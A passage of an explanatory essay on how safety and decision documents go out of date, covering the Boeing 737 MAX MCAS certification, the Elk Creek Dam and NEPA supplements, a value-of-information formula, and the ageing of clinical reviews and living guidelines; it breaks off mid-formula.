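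In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether the failure of one sensor could cause trouble. The same engineer asked for a further investigation in June 2016, after a test pilot found that MCAS was undoing his attempts to trim the aircraft. Trimming resets the stabiliser so that the pilot does not have to keep pulling on the column. A colleague wrote that he did not consider it a safety issue, though a pilot might fight MCAS and end up badly out of trim. Participants at a meeting on 22 June decided that a false sensor reading did not justify another redesign. Boeing later told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had judged repeated activation no worse than a single one. They had kept their reasoning in an email, outside the formal certification records.

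The size of each movement should have made that judgement harder to defend. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two activations if the pilot did not counter them. Two activations at the new limit move the stabiliser five degrees, which would have taken nine activations at the old limit. MCAS activated more than twenty times in the last six minutes of the Lion Air flight, and the crew countered most of the movements but did not fully counter those at the end.

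For commercial reasons, Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to qualify for the MAX with no more than Level B training, the FAA's term for training that can be a computer course with a test and needs no simulator. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system that adjusts the stabiliser automatically, because presenting it as new might lead to more certification work and training. The description was technically accurate, but it made FAA engineers less likely to examine MCAS from scratch.

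Three hours after the scheduled start of the meeting that approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed the FAA asking permission to remove MCAS from the crew manual and training material. He wrote that MCAS operated far outside normal flight conditions, which had been a fair description of the earlier version. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether he knew about the redesign. The FAA agreed to the removal, which left the board that set training requirements unable to judge what pilots needed to know about MCAS. Southwest Airlines had received a presentation on the system in 2014, but it also described the earlier, weaker design.

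### Whether low speed made the change harmless

After the crashes, defenders of the decision not to do another safety assessment argued that the change had not affected the most critical phase of flight, by which they meant high-speed cruise. The argument has some basis in physics, because the force on a stabiliser grows with the square of the airspeed. At half the speed, the stabiliser has to move four times as far to have the same effect. The new limit of 2.5 degrees was 4.2 times the old limit of 0.6, so the push on the nose would have been roughly the same if MCAS used the new limit only at about half the speed at which it had used the old one.

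This explains why a competent engineer might have chosen the larger figure, but the reasoning holds only when MCAS is responding to a real stall. When a sensor gives a falsely high angle of attack, the aircraft may not be slow, or may not stay slow, because it accelerates as the nose drops. The stabiliser stays where MCAS left it, and if the speed doubles, the same setting pushes the nose down four times as hard.

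The phase of flight is also a poor guide to the danger. Both aircraft were climbing after take-off, close to the ground, when MCAS activated, and the crews had less time to work out what was happening than they would have had at cruising height. The defence compares how strongly the two versions push the nose when they work properly, but a hazard assessment has to compare them when they malfunction. That comparison would also have included the loss of the g-force condition, the longer activation and the possibility of several activations in a row.

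### The risk estimate between the crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that gave pilots a procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which included switching off its electric motor. The directive did not mention MCAS. Boeing described the system to airlines three days later.

In December the FAA reassessed the risk using its standard method for airliners already in service. It calculated that the MAX fleet could have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected MCAS. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software.

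The estimate was new and alarming, but it applied only if Boeing made no correction. The FAA had already sent pilots instructions and expected a permanent repair. A wait of several months can also seem tolerable when the risk is given as a total for the fleet's whole life. Fifteen crashes spread evenly over forty-five years, for example, would mean one every three years.

A cruder calculation is less reassuring. The MAX had been carrying passengers for seventeen months when the first one crashed. The second crash came 132 days later. At a constant rate of one crash in seventeen months, the chance of at least one more crash in 132 days is 1 − e^(−4.3/17), or a little over one in five. A single accident is weak evidence for a rate. The directive should have lowered the rate, but the fleet was growing, which would have raised it. Anyone who wanted to keep the MAX in service during those months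 therefore needed good reason to think the directive would work.

The directive relied on much the same assumption as the original safety assessment, that a crew would recognise the problem and carry out the right procedure in time. The Lion Air aircraft's previous flight gave some support for this assumption, because a different crew had met the same fault, used the switches and landed safely. The captain had first turned the switches off and then on again, and the problem had returned.

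The Ethiopian Airlines crew also discussed the switches, and flight recorder data suggest that they used them. By then the aircraft was out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. With the electric motor off, pilots must turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the force needed increases with speed and with how far the aircraft is out of trim. About half a minute before impact the electric motor was working again, and five seconds after the crew's last inputs MCAS pushed the nose down again. The NTSB found that the pilots on all three flights did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

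Other papers from these months also left the old assumptions in place. In January 2019 Boeing told the FAA that its reasons for omitting MCAS from pilots' training were still valid. In February FAA staff drafted a review of how the agency had certified MCAS. They found gaps in what Boeing had supplied but no breach of the rules, and the FAA never finalised the draft. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, three days after the second crash, and was the last aviation authority to do so. Boeing then redesigned MCAS to use both sensors.

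### Rules for late design changes since the crashes

The finding that Boeing had broken no rules suggested a weakness in them. When a manufacturer modifies an existing aircraft, the FAA concentrates on the parts that change and the parts that the change affects. The angle-of-attack sensors were in neither group because Boeing had carried them over from the previous 737, but MCAS had made a faulty reading far more dangerous. Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA also examine the parts that affect a change. They wanted manufacturers to report any change in a function as early as possible, whatever the function's preliminary hazard grade. Otherwise, a change could make the grade out of date and still escape attention because of that grade.

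Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires airliner manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about their designs, including how any system that acts on the flight controls without a pilot's command works and how it can fail. Manufacturers must also report newly discovered information, or a change in design or analysis, that would materially alter what they have already submitted. This requirement triggers revisions, as management-of-change rules do in chemical plants, and it would very probably have covered both the increase to 2.5 degrees and the ten-second response.

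The manufacturer still has to recognise that a change is material, and in 2016 Boeing reassessed the hazard grade and concluded that the change did not affect it. The Act partly addresses this problem by requiring the FAA to set several milestones during certification at which it checks whether changes have made a system novel or unusual, even if the manufacturer sees no reason to ask for a review.

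In August 2024 the FAA also issued a general rule on system safety assessments, based on an advisory committee's work from 2001. It sets common criteria for judging failures in an airliner's systems, including its flight controls. Better criteria would help with a weak assessment like the one for MCAS, but the duty to tell the FAA when the design has changed comes from the 2020 Act.

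## The Elk Creek Dam and the duty to supplement an environmental statement

Anyone drafting a duty to update a document has to decide how much must change before the duty applies. The 2020 aircraft law uses the word "materially", which people can interpret differently. In 1989, the US Supreme Court faced a similar question about environmental documents in a dispute over an unfinished dam in Oregon. It held that an agency must update its document if the new information matters enough to a decision the agency still has to make. This test can favor agencies that build quickly, because they have fewer decisions left.

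### Environmental impact statements

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires a federal agency to write an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The agency must describe the likely effects, the harm it cannot avoid, the alternatives, and the resources it would permanently commit. It publishes a draft first, so that other agencies and the public can object while there is still time to change the plan. The Act allows an agency to carry out a harmful project, such as flooding a valley, if it has first examined the effects carefully and told the public about them.

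An agency updates a finished statement by writing a supplement, which goes through the same draft and comment stages as the original. This takes far more work than amending a page, so agencies have a reason to avoid it.

### From the first statement to the lawsuit

In 1962 Congress authorised the Army Corps of Engineers to build three dams in Oregon's Rogue River Basin, chiefly to control floods. The Corps finished two, Lost Creek and Applegate, by 1981. The third, on a tributary called Elk Creek, was to be 238 feet high, cost about $100 million and provide benefits worth almost $5 million a year. Justice John Paul Stevens recounted the history of the dam's documents in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989).

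The Corps completed its statement for Elk Creek in 1971, then bought 26,000 acres and moved residents, a county road and utilities. It had admitted in the statement that it did not know enough about turbidity, or cloudiness from suspended sediment. Turbidity mattered because the Rogue is one of the country's best fishing rivers, and trout and salmon cannot easily see a lure in cloudy water. Engineers modelled the problem in 1974 and drafted a supplement in 1975, but the governor asked the Corps to suspend the project, and it held the supplement back until it could observe Lost Creek Dam in operation. Measurements there in 1979 made the engineers more confident in their model. Waiting was sensible because the neighbouring dam tested the forecast at full scale.

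The Corps issued the final supplement in December 1980. It predicted that changes in turbidity would have no major effect on fish production, though they might sometimes spoil the fishing. It also acknowledged that the dam would block large numbers of migrating fish from their spawning grounds. A hatchery on the Rogue would replace those fish, using about 14% of its capacity. On 19 February 1982 the Corps' division engineer decided to build the dam if Congress supplied the money. Congress supplied it in August 1985.

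By then two more pieces of information existed. In 1982 the Soil Conservation Service, another federal agency, had mapped the soils near the creek, and opponents of the dam later argued that the maps indicated that the water would be muddier than the Corps had predicted. On 21 February 1985 two state fisheries biologists wrote an internal note, the Cramer Memorandum, about a draft study of Lost Creek Dam. Warmer water below that dam had caused young spring chinook salmon to emerge too early, and fewer survived. The biologists estimated that one extra degree Celsius in January would cut survival by 60–80%. They also suspected that Lost Creek Dam had contributed to disease outbreaks that killed an estimated 76% of fall chinook before spawning in 1979 and 32% in 1980.

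In October 1985, four Oregon groups representing conservationists, anglers and river guides sued to make the Corps write a second supplement before it built anything. The Corps instead issued a short information report in January 1986, explaining why the new material did not require one. The trial judge, James Burns, accepted this and refused to stop the project. Burns (1994), in *Oregon Natural Resources Council v. Marsh*, recalled that he had granted a short stay so the groups could ask the appeals court to halt the work during their appeal. That court declined, and the Corps started building. In 1987 a different panel of the same court decided that the Corps should have written the supplement, and Burns had to order a halt. Eugene Weekly (2008) reported that the dam was by then 83 feet high, about a third of its planned height.

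### The Supreme Court's reasoning

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the appeals court on this point in May 1989. Stevens acknowledged that the Act does not mention updating a statement after the agency has approved a project, but he found the duty in the Act's purpose. Congress wanted to stop agencies from acting on incomplete information and regretting it when it was too late, and an agency would defeat this purpose if it could ignore new evidence just because it had given its initial approval. Regulations from the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversaw the Act, supported his reading. They required a supplement if an agency substantially changed its plans or if significant new circumstances or information emerged. The first condition suits a case like Boeing's redesign of MCAS, and the second a case like the water company's letter to the bus company.

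The duty could not extend to every new fact, however, or an agency would never finish. The Court had already made this argument in 1944, when it reasoned that some time always passes between the end of evidence-gathering and the decision, and that if the parties could demand a new hearing whenever circumstances changed in the meantime, no decision would ever be final.

Stevens wrote that the duty to supplement depends on "the value of the new information to the still pending decisionmaking process". An agency must write a supplement if it still has a major action to take and the new information shows that this action will affect the environment significantly in a way, or to an extent, that it has not already considered. Old facts alone do not require a supplement, and an agency with no major action left to take need not supplement even a badly misleading statement. The Court applied this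 limit strictly in 2004, in a dispute over off-road vehicles on federal land in Utah. It held that the government had completed its action when it approved a land-use plan, so it had no duty to supplement the statement behind the plan, although managers went on using the plan.

The parties also disagreed about who should judge the new information. The groups argued that its significance was a legal question, which judges should answer for themselves. Stevens replied that the dispute was really about fish and sediment, and that judges should leave it to people with technical training. A court should overturn the agency's decision only if it was arbitrary or capricious. Where specialists disagree, the agency may rely on its own qualified experts even if judges find other experts more convincing. But the agency must first take a "hard look" at the new evidence. Judges must read the record to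 check that it did, and they should not automatically accept an agency's wish to close the matter.

The Corps had done enough to pass this test. Its staff agreed that warm water can harm young salmon, but pointed out that nobody had validated the biologists' model. State scientists had since reduced the estimated loss from 60–80% to 30–40% for a one-degree rise. The Corps expected the dam to warm the river noticeably in only three months of the year it studied, by at most 0.6 degrees. It argued that smaller floods and choosing the depth from which the dam released water could offset this. On disease, it noted that salmon had also died before spawning in the years before Lost Creek Dam, and that no similar outbreak had followed the completion of Applegate Dam. Two outside experts it hired both found weaknesses in the underlying study, though one called it laudable in other respects. The soil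 maps mattered even less to Stevens, because the engineers had also based their turbidity forecasts on water samples.

These answers reduced the concern about warm water without removing it. If the loss is proportional to the warming, 0.6 degrees would still mean losing 18–24% of the young salmon on the revised estimate, before any offsetting effects. Stevens himself called the Corps' decision "perhaps disputable". He is less convincing about the memorandum. The Corps did not receive a copy until after the groups had sued, and he took the biologists' failure to send it promptly as a sign that their concerns were not very significant. But they had written it to warn their own department that it could lose much of its credibility over the dam. British intelligence officers and Boeing engineers also kept important doubts inside their own organisations, and their silence did not mean the doubts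 were minor.

### What became of the dam

The Corps won in the Supreme Court but still could not finish the dam. The appeals court had also found in 1987 that the Corps had failed to consider the combined effects of all three dams, and the government's lawyers did not ask the Supreme Court to review that finding. Burns wrote that their reasons still baffled him. He kept the injunction in place until the Corps wrote a second supplement, which it issued in May 1991. In January 1992 the division engineer approved a version of the dam for flood control only.

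The dispute over new information in 1985 had been about warm water, disease and mud, but by this time there was also new evidence about wild fish populations. In 1991 a committee of the American Fisheries Society rated the Rogue's wild coho salmon as at high risk of extinction. In November 1992 the Forest Service and the Bureau of Land Management, which managed the protected part of the river, determined that the unfinished dam was already unreasonably harming the river's fish. It obstructed their access to about 27 miles of coho habitat and 55 miles of steelhead habitat. The two agencies also cited newer research showing that hatchery fish weaken wild populations by breeding with them. This research undermined an assumption the Corps had depended on in 1980, that a hatchery could make up for the lost spawning grounds.

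Burns ruled in 1994 that the Corps had dealt adequately with the combined effects of the dams but had not taken a hard look at the newer evidence. He let the Corps decide whether to prepare another supplement, but required a reasoned explanation if it decided against one. The appeals court reversed him on the combined effects in *Oregon Natural Resources Council v. Marsh* (Fletcher, 1995). According to Oregon Wild, which led the lawsuit under an earlier name, the court also cited the Corps' failure to examine the scarcity of wild coho.

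The Corps now needed a third supplement. According to its *Final Supplemental Environmental Assessment Fish Passage Corridor Elk Creek Project*, it told Congress in November 1995 that it would not do the studies, because of the ruling and the state of the federal budget. Nobody therefore knows whether the Corps would have found in favour of the dam after a full review.

The Corps trapped salmon below the dam and trucked them around it, which Eugene Weekly said cost over $200,000 a year. The government listed the coho as threatened in 1997, and in January 1998 the Corps decided to cut a gap through the dam. In the budgets for 2003 to 2005, Congress barred the Corps from spending project money on the gap. *Elk Creek Dam Notching Moves Forward* (O'Keefe, 2008) reports that the Corps awarded a $7.9 million contract for the work in March 2008. *Corps'pondent* (U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, 2008),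 a staff newsletter, describes the last of nine blasts, on 17 August, and the creek's return to its original course in September. The Corps left most of the structure standing in case a later Congress wanted to finish it.

### The value of information as a formula

Stevens gave no numbers, but his test resembles a standard idea in decision theory, that information is worth only as much as the better choices it leads to. Suppose that a new fact casts doubt on a project. Revising the decision document is worthwhile if

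p × L > C + D

where p is the chance that the new fact will change the choice, L is the loss that the new choice would still avoid, C is the cost of the revision and D is the cost of the delay.

A hypothetical dam would cost $100 million, the projected cost of Elk Creek, and bring benefits worth $150 million over its life. The agency estimates in its statement that the environmental harm would be $10 million. A new report suggests that the dam would destroy a salmon run and that the true harm is $120 million. If the report is right, the dam would leave the public $70 million worse off (100 + 120 − 150). The agency thinks there is a 20% chance that the report is right. A full revision would settle the question, but it would cost $1 million and delay the project for a year, losing $5 million in benefits.

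Before construction, the expected gain from revising is 20% of $70 million, or $14 million, and the cost is $6 million, so the agency should revise. Suppose instead that it has already spent half the money when the report arrives. It cannot get that $50 million back, so stopping would avoid a loss of only $20 million, and the expected gain falls to $4 million. Delay also costs more, say $3 million, because the agency has to pay an idle contractor.

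| | Before construction | Half-way through | Half-way through, with stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the report is right | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Loss avoidable by stopping | $70 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Expected gain from revising | $14 million | $4 million | $8 million |
| Cost of revision and delay | $6 million | $9 million | $9 million |
| Worth revising? | Yes | No | No |

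In the last column, further studies have doubled the chance that the report is right. The statement is now less reliable than it was before construction, but revising it is no longer worthwhile. Half-way through construction, a revision is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds 45%, compared with about 9% at the start. Once the agency has spent $70 million, stopping would be no better than finishing, even if the report were certain to be right, so a revision could not improve the agency's choice.

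The example makes stopping look cheaper than it often is, because it assumes that an abandoned dam is harmless. If the agency had to pay $7.9 million to open a gap in the dam, as at Elk Creek, stopping would save only about $12 million and the threshold would rise to about 74%. An unfinished dam may also provide none of the benefits. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers calculated that even the smallest annual flood at Elk Creek carried about 15 times as much water as the unfinished dam could hold.

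An agency that reasons this way ignores what it has already spent and finishes the dam because the benefits exceed the remaining cost. A decision maker new to the project would reach the same answer, so the agency is not escalating its commitment as Staw's students did.

p is the hardest number to estimate, since an agency usually learns how likely a revision is to change its decision by doing part of the revision. L depends on how much value is placed on a salmon run. A revision may also lead to a different dam rather than no dam. In 1992, with a third of the dam built, the Corps could still choose to run Elk Creek for flood control only. Where such changes are possible, L can stay large well into construction.

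### The builder's incentive

The agency largely controls how fast L shrinks, so the test favours an agency that starts work quickly and is slow to look for bad news. At Elk Creek, the biologists wrote their memorandum six months before Congress provided the construction money and about a year before work began. A review at that point would have cost little compared with what it might have saved. By the time the appeals court ruled that the Corps should have written a supplement, the dam was already a third of its planned height. Neither Stevens nor Burns suggested that the Corps had hurried in order to shrink L, and the Corps did not have the memorandum until the lawsuit was under way.

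An agency can get a similar advantage by building a large project in stages. In 1986 Burns refused to require a single new statement on all three dams because, according to ELR's summary, *Oregon Natural Resources Council v. Marsh* (1986), he considered it illogical to write one in retrospect when two were complete. This makes sense if the only question is what a document can still achieve, since a new statement could not reverse the construction of Lost Creek Dam. But it also means that with each dam an agency finishes, a review can change less of the project.

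Judges can limit the incentive by halting work early, but a halt is expensive if the new information turns out to be wrong. It might be better for judges to assess the information's value as of the date the agency could first have obtained it, rather than the day of the hearing. An agency would then gain nothing in court by continuing to build in the meantime. Judges would sometimes have to order a review that no longer made economic sense, in order to deter other agencies from doing the same.

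A quick first review also helps. The Corps wrote its information report within about three months of the lawsuit, while the second supplement took more than fourteen months from Burns's February 1990 order to publication. If a quick review costing $1 million in all could settle the question in the worked example, the half-way threshold would fall from 45% to 5%. But the agency that wants the dam also writes the review. Under the Corps' rules at the time, an information report was for cases where staff clearly understood that they did not need a supplement, so they had to reach that conclusion before choosing this type of document. Outside experts, like the two the Corps hired, are a partial safeguard.

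### Sierra Club v. EPA

In 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lost a case because it had not given the kind of explanation that saved the Corps. Under the Clean Air Act, a state with polluted air has to send the EPA a plan for meeting the national standard. In 2004 California produced one for ozone, the main ingredient of smog, in the San Joaquin Valley. The plan relied on an inventory of emissions, including nitrogen oxides from vehicles, which help form ozone. In 2007 a newer version of the state's vehicle model gave substantially higher figures for nitrogen oxides, but the EPA approved the plan in 2010 using the old figures. According to Gould's (2012) opinion for the appeals court, the Sierra Club and other groups argued that the EPA knew by then that the inventory was outdated and inaccurate.

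The EPA defended its approval by citing guidance and past practice under which data had to be current when a state submitted its plan, not when the agency approved it, according to Midpage's summary of *Sierra Club v. United States* (2012). This fixed evidence cut-off has some merit, since residents keep breathing smog while a state revises its plan. But the court found the approval arbitrary and capricious because the EPA had used data current only as of 2004, according to ELR's *Sierra Club v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2012). The EPA had not explained the significant gap between the old and new estimates, as Courthouse News reported in *Court Cautions Against Outdated Air Standards*.

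Timing also weakened the EPA's position. The new figures were available about three years before it decided, and it had built nothing that would make changing course expensive. The decision also depended on the inventory, because if vehicles emitted more than the state had assumed, cuts that had been calculated to be sufficient might not be enough to meet the standard. After this ruling, an agency can probably still keep to an earlier cut-off for data, but it has to acknowledge the newer figures and explain why they do not change its decision.

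### The law in late 2026

Congress amended NEPA in June 2023, mainly to speed up reviews. An agency now generally has two years to finish an impact statement and 150 pages to write it in, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex project. The amendments also cover programmatic reviews, which assess a whole programme, such as oil and gas leasing across a region, and which agencies reuse when they assess individual projects. An agency may rely on such a review for five years without re-examining it, unless there are substantial new circumstances or information about the significance of the harm. After five years, it may rely on the review only if it first re-evaluates the analysis and the underlying assumptions to make sure they remain valid.

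During the first five years, the agency can keep using the review until somebody notices that something has changed. After the five-year limit, it has to check the review's assumptions even if nobody has complained, which helps to catch gradual change. But five years may be too long for a fast-moving subject and needlessly short for a slow one. Congress also set no such limit for an ordinary statement on a single project like Elk Creek.

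The regulations that Stevens cited are no longer in force. After a presidential order of January 2025, CEQ withdrew its NEPA regulations, effective that April, and made the withdrawal final in January 2026. Agencies now follow their own procedures, many of which they rewrote in the summer of 2025. The duty to supplement should survive, because Stevens derived it from the purpose of the Act and used the regulations only as support. But without a common rule, agencies may apply different thresholds for what counts as significant.

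In May 2025 the Supreme Court also told judges to interfere less with agencies' statements. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of north-eastern Utah. An appeals court had faulted the environmental statement for not looking closely enough at the drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, held that courts must give agencies substantial deference on how much to examine. He added that a flawed statement does not necessarily require a court to overturn the approval, at least without reason to believe the agency might have rejected the project after a fuller analysis.

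Kavanaugh's rule on remedies closely resembles p in the formula, though he was not writing about supplements. A group that proves a statement stale may now also have to show that a current one could have changed the agency's decision. That requirement seems fair when the new fact is trivial. But p is also low when an agency is determined to build regardless of the evidence, and a group could lose for that reason alone.

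## Clinical reviews and guidelines, where the rate of ageing has been measured

Congress gave agencies five years before they must recheck a programmatic environmental review. In medicine, researchers have measured how long comparable documents stay current. About half of the reviews and guidelines they followed needed updating within six years, and a few were already out of date when published. Some medical organisations now revise their documents continuously, which keeps them more current but takes more staff time and makes it easier to mistake chance for a real effect.

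### How treatment decisions depend on reviews

A single trial seldom settles how doctors should treat a disease. In a systematic review, researchers use a stated method to find every study of a question, judge the quality of each and summarise the results. They often include a meta-analysis, which averages the results of several trials, giving more weight to larger ones. A panel of clinicians, researchers and sometimes patients uses such reviews to write a clinical guideline, which recommends how to treat a condition. New studies can therefore change a review's findings and the recommendations based on them, as *Processes for updating guidelines* explains.

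A review's evidence cut-off is the date of its last literature search, and its decision points are all the later occasions when a doctor chooses a treatment. New information about the Elk Creek Dam became less valuable as the dam was built, but doctors treat new stroke patients every day, so correcting a stroke guideline can be as valuable in its tenth year as in its first.

### How long reviews and guidelines last

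Researchers measure this with survival analysis, a method for estimating how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. Suppose someone follows ten reviews. One needs updating after a year. Two were published two years before the study ended and are still sound when it ends. Of the other seven, one needs updating after three years. Each time a review needs updating, researchers calculate the share of the reviews under observation that do not. They then multiply these shares to estimate how many last three years, which here gives 9/10 × 6/7, or 77%. Counting the two recent reviews as having lasted three years would give 80%, but nobody observed them for that long.

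In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007), Shojania and colleagues applied this method to 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures published between 1995 and 2005. They counted a review as needing an update if new trials changed the statistical significance of a main result or a death rate, or changed the size of the effect by at least half. They also counted new evidence of harm, different descriptions of how well a treatment worked, and new caveats that would affect doctors' decisions. To find these, they compared each review's wording with newer meta-analyses, guidelines, textbooks and pivotal trials. A trial was pivotal if it was at least three times as large as the largest earlier one or appeared in one of five leading journals.

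Of the 100 reviews, 57 met at least one criterion, and the median time for a review to do so was 5.5 years. For 23% it took less than two years, and 7% were out of date at publication. Reviews of heart disease went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of the others. The researchers assessed the new evidence without specialists in each subject, so they may have misjudged how much some of it mattered.

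A review ages between its last search and its publication. Of these reviews, 4% needed updating within a year of their last search, compared with 15% within a year of publication. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* examined 300 reviews and found a median of 8.0 months between the last search and publication. The delay can be longer for guidelines. In *Up‐to‐dateness of German patient versions of clinical practice guidelines*, the median time from the literature search was 25 months to the guideline and 36 months to the simplified version for patients.

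*Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001) assessed 17 guidelines from that US government agency. Shekelle and colleagues surveyed the experts who had written them and searched for newer evidence. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the researchers could not decide about the last. They estimated that half of such guidelines would be outdated after 5.8 years and a tenth after 3.6 years. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, they based their advice to recheck guidelines every three years on the lower end of the uncertainty range for the 3.6-year estimate. That was 2.6 years, slightly shorter than the interval they recommended.

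The agency's report on the same guidelines, *Current Validity of AHRQ Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2002), advised withdrawing the seven, including those on depression, heart failure and cataracts. New evidence against one key recommendation was enough to put a guideline in this group. But a guideline can contain many recommendations. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* cites a heart failure guideline with 37, and raises the question of how many must be invalid before the whole guideline needs updating.

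Researchers in Spain avoided this problem by following individual recommendations. They sampled 113 from four national guidelines, on depression, prostate cancer, stroke prevention and childhood obesity, and counted a recommendation as out of date once a published study could justify changing it. One year after the original literature search, 92% of the recommendations were still valid, and after four years 78% were. Even when most of its recommendations are valid, a guideline can be almost certain to contain one that is out of date. If each recommendation in a guideline of 37 had a 92% chance of lasting a year, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would last is 0.92³⁷, or less than 5%.

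| Documents followed | Out of date after 1 year | After 2 years | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, counted from publication | 15% | 23% | Half after 5.5 years |
| The same reviews, counted from the last search | 4% | 11% | |
| US guidelines | | | 10% after 3.6 years, half after 5.8 years |
| Spanish recommendations, counted from the last search | 8% | 14% | 19% after 3 years, 22% after 4 years |

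The Spanish figures depend heavily on judgement. Clinicians and a methodologist sorted the new studies into those that could justify a change and those that could not, and they agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Boeing's engineers had similar trouble judging whether a change to one function was material, but these experts had no product to defend. Nine of the new studies reversed the direction of a recommendation, but all nine concerned the same recommendation, on drug treatment for depression.

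### Old documents that are still sound

More recent studies have mostly counted revisions, which is easier than testing whether a document is still right. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, examined 8,477 reviews from Cochrane, an international organisation that produces reviews of health care. Authors had never updated 64.3% of them. For the rest, the median gap between versions was 57.2 months, nearly five years. Li and colleagues warn that some of the never-updated reviews may still be current because no important new study has appeared.

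Earlier research supports this warning. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* cites findings that only 3–9% of updated Cochrane reviews reached different results and conclusions. The 57% in Shojania's sample is much higher, but the two figures measure different things. Shojania and his colleagues chose reviews that a journal for clinicians had selected, and they counted a larger effect or a new caveat as a change even if the main conclusion stood. Cochrane's policy was to update reviews every two years, whether or not there was new evidence.

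A panel may have to read several new pieces of evidence for each one that helps to change a cancer guideline. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes a one-year study of 20 cancer guidelines, in which researchers found 80 new pieces of evidence relevant to 17 of them. Nineteen of the 80 pieces helped to change recommendations in six guidelines, and the other 61 supported the existing advice.

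The highest recent figure comes from Colombia, where *Developing a strategy for identifying recommendations prioritized for implementation* classed 44.4% of 958 recommendations as outdated, including 53.8% of those from the health ministry and 28.9% of those from the World Health Organization (WHO). The paper also has a "close to outdated" category, which suggests that it measured age rather than checking each recommendation against new evidence.

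### How a living guideline works

A living review is a systematic review that researchers keep updating as new evidence appears. The idea was proposed in 2014 because trial results typically took 2.5 to 6.5 years to reach a published review, according to *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026). In a living guideline, a panel updates recommendations in the same way, one at a time. An ordinary WHO guideline on maternal health takes one to two years to produce, and *Developing and applying a 'living guidelines' approach to WHO recommendations* describes expected savings from not revisiting recommendations that new evidence is unlikely to change.

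Australia's guidelines for treating Covid-19 followed this model. *The National COVID‐19 Clinical Evidence Taskforce* describes how expert panels first chose which questions to review constantly. They favoured questions that affected many patients, divided doctors in practice, had uncertain evidence and were likely to attract new studies. Staff then searched databases every day, including servers where researchers post papers before peer review, and extracted data from any relevant study. The taskforce published revised recommendations on a digital platform, and the national medical research council regularly approved them.

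After each search, someone has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to justify changing the recommendation. *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews* (Millard, Synnot and colleagues, 2019) followed six teams that had chosen different triggers for revising their reviews. A team studying blood thinners for cancer patients would publish a new version only if new evidence changed its conclusions. A team studying how to get children to eat more fruit and vegetables revised its review every four months regardless, and was the only one to publish a full new version during the pilot. Waiting until the conclusions change saves work, but readers then need another way to learn that the team is still searching. The blood-thinner team published a monthly note with the date of the latest search and any new studies.

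Each full revision also needs its own version number or citation, so that a doctor can tell which text a hospital's protocol came from. Authors need a rule for ending continuous updates, which the reporting standard *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)* asks them to state in advance. They might stop when the evidence becomes conclusive, the question no longer matters much, they expect no more studies, or the money runs out.

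Guideline panels can respond to new evidence quickly, as they did with the steroid dexamethasone. On 16 June 2020 RECOVERY, a large British trial, reported that the drug had reduced deaths among Covid-19 patients on ventilators by about a third. The guideline panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended it nine days later, on 25 June. WHO recommended it in a living guideline on 2 September, 78 days after the announcement. The extra weeks gave WHO a broader base of evidence, because its panel also considered other steroid trials. Both intervals are much shorter than 2.5 years.

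### Staff time and abandoned versions

The work of keeping a review up to date varies widely. In the six pilots, teams screened between three and 300 search results a month, and authors spent between five minutes and 32 hours. The review of the Zika virus started with 101 studies and gained 96 more during the pilot. Work also builds up when updates are infrequent. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* describes a review of nerve pain in animals that was updated after three years, with 11,000 new publications to screen.

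Even finding the stale parts of a guideline takes a lot of work. The Spanish researchers and their helpers spent 1,171 hours on four guidelines, nearly half of it sorting search results and matching them to recommendations. Natarajan and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, screened titles and abstracts without missing any study that people later judged eligible. This reduced the work by an estimated 65–85%. They also cite a survey of 34 automated tools, of which only one helped with publishing an update. Teams can therefore automate much of the search, but people still have to interpret the new evidence.

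Many teams stop updating their living reviews without telling anyone. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) examined 25 reviews that Cochrane had labelled as living and found that just over half had never been updated. Only four had more than one update. Natarajan and colleagues report that, in a wider survey of 76 living reviews, 42% of those with a planned schedule had gone more than three times the planned interval without an update, and none of the 76 carried a notice of retirement. An abandoned living review can mislead readers more than an ordinary old one, because they will assume from the label that someone is still checking for new studies.

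Other documents based on a guideline can also fall behind it. The German patient versions appeared a median of 7.5 months after the guidelines they summarised. If a panel changes a recommendation every few months, patients may always be reading an outdated version.

### The statistical cost of frequent revision

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. This limits the chance of a false positive to 5% when they test once, but each time they repeat the test after a new trial, they add another chance of a false positive.

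Suppose a treatment has no effect, and trials of equal size arrive one after another. Each trial gives a score z, which measures how far its result is from zero and varies by chance around zero with a standard deviation of one. After k trials, the score for the combined evidence is

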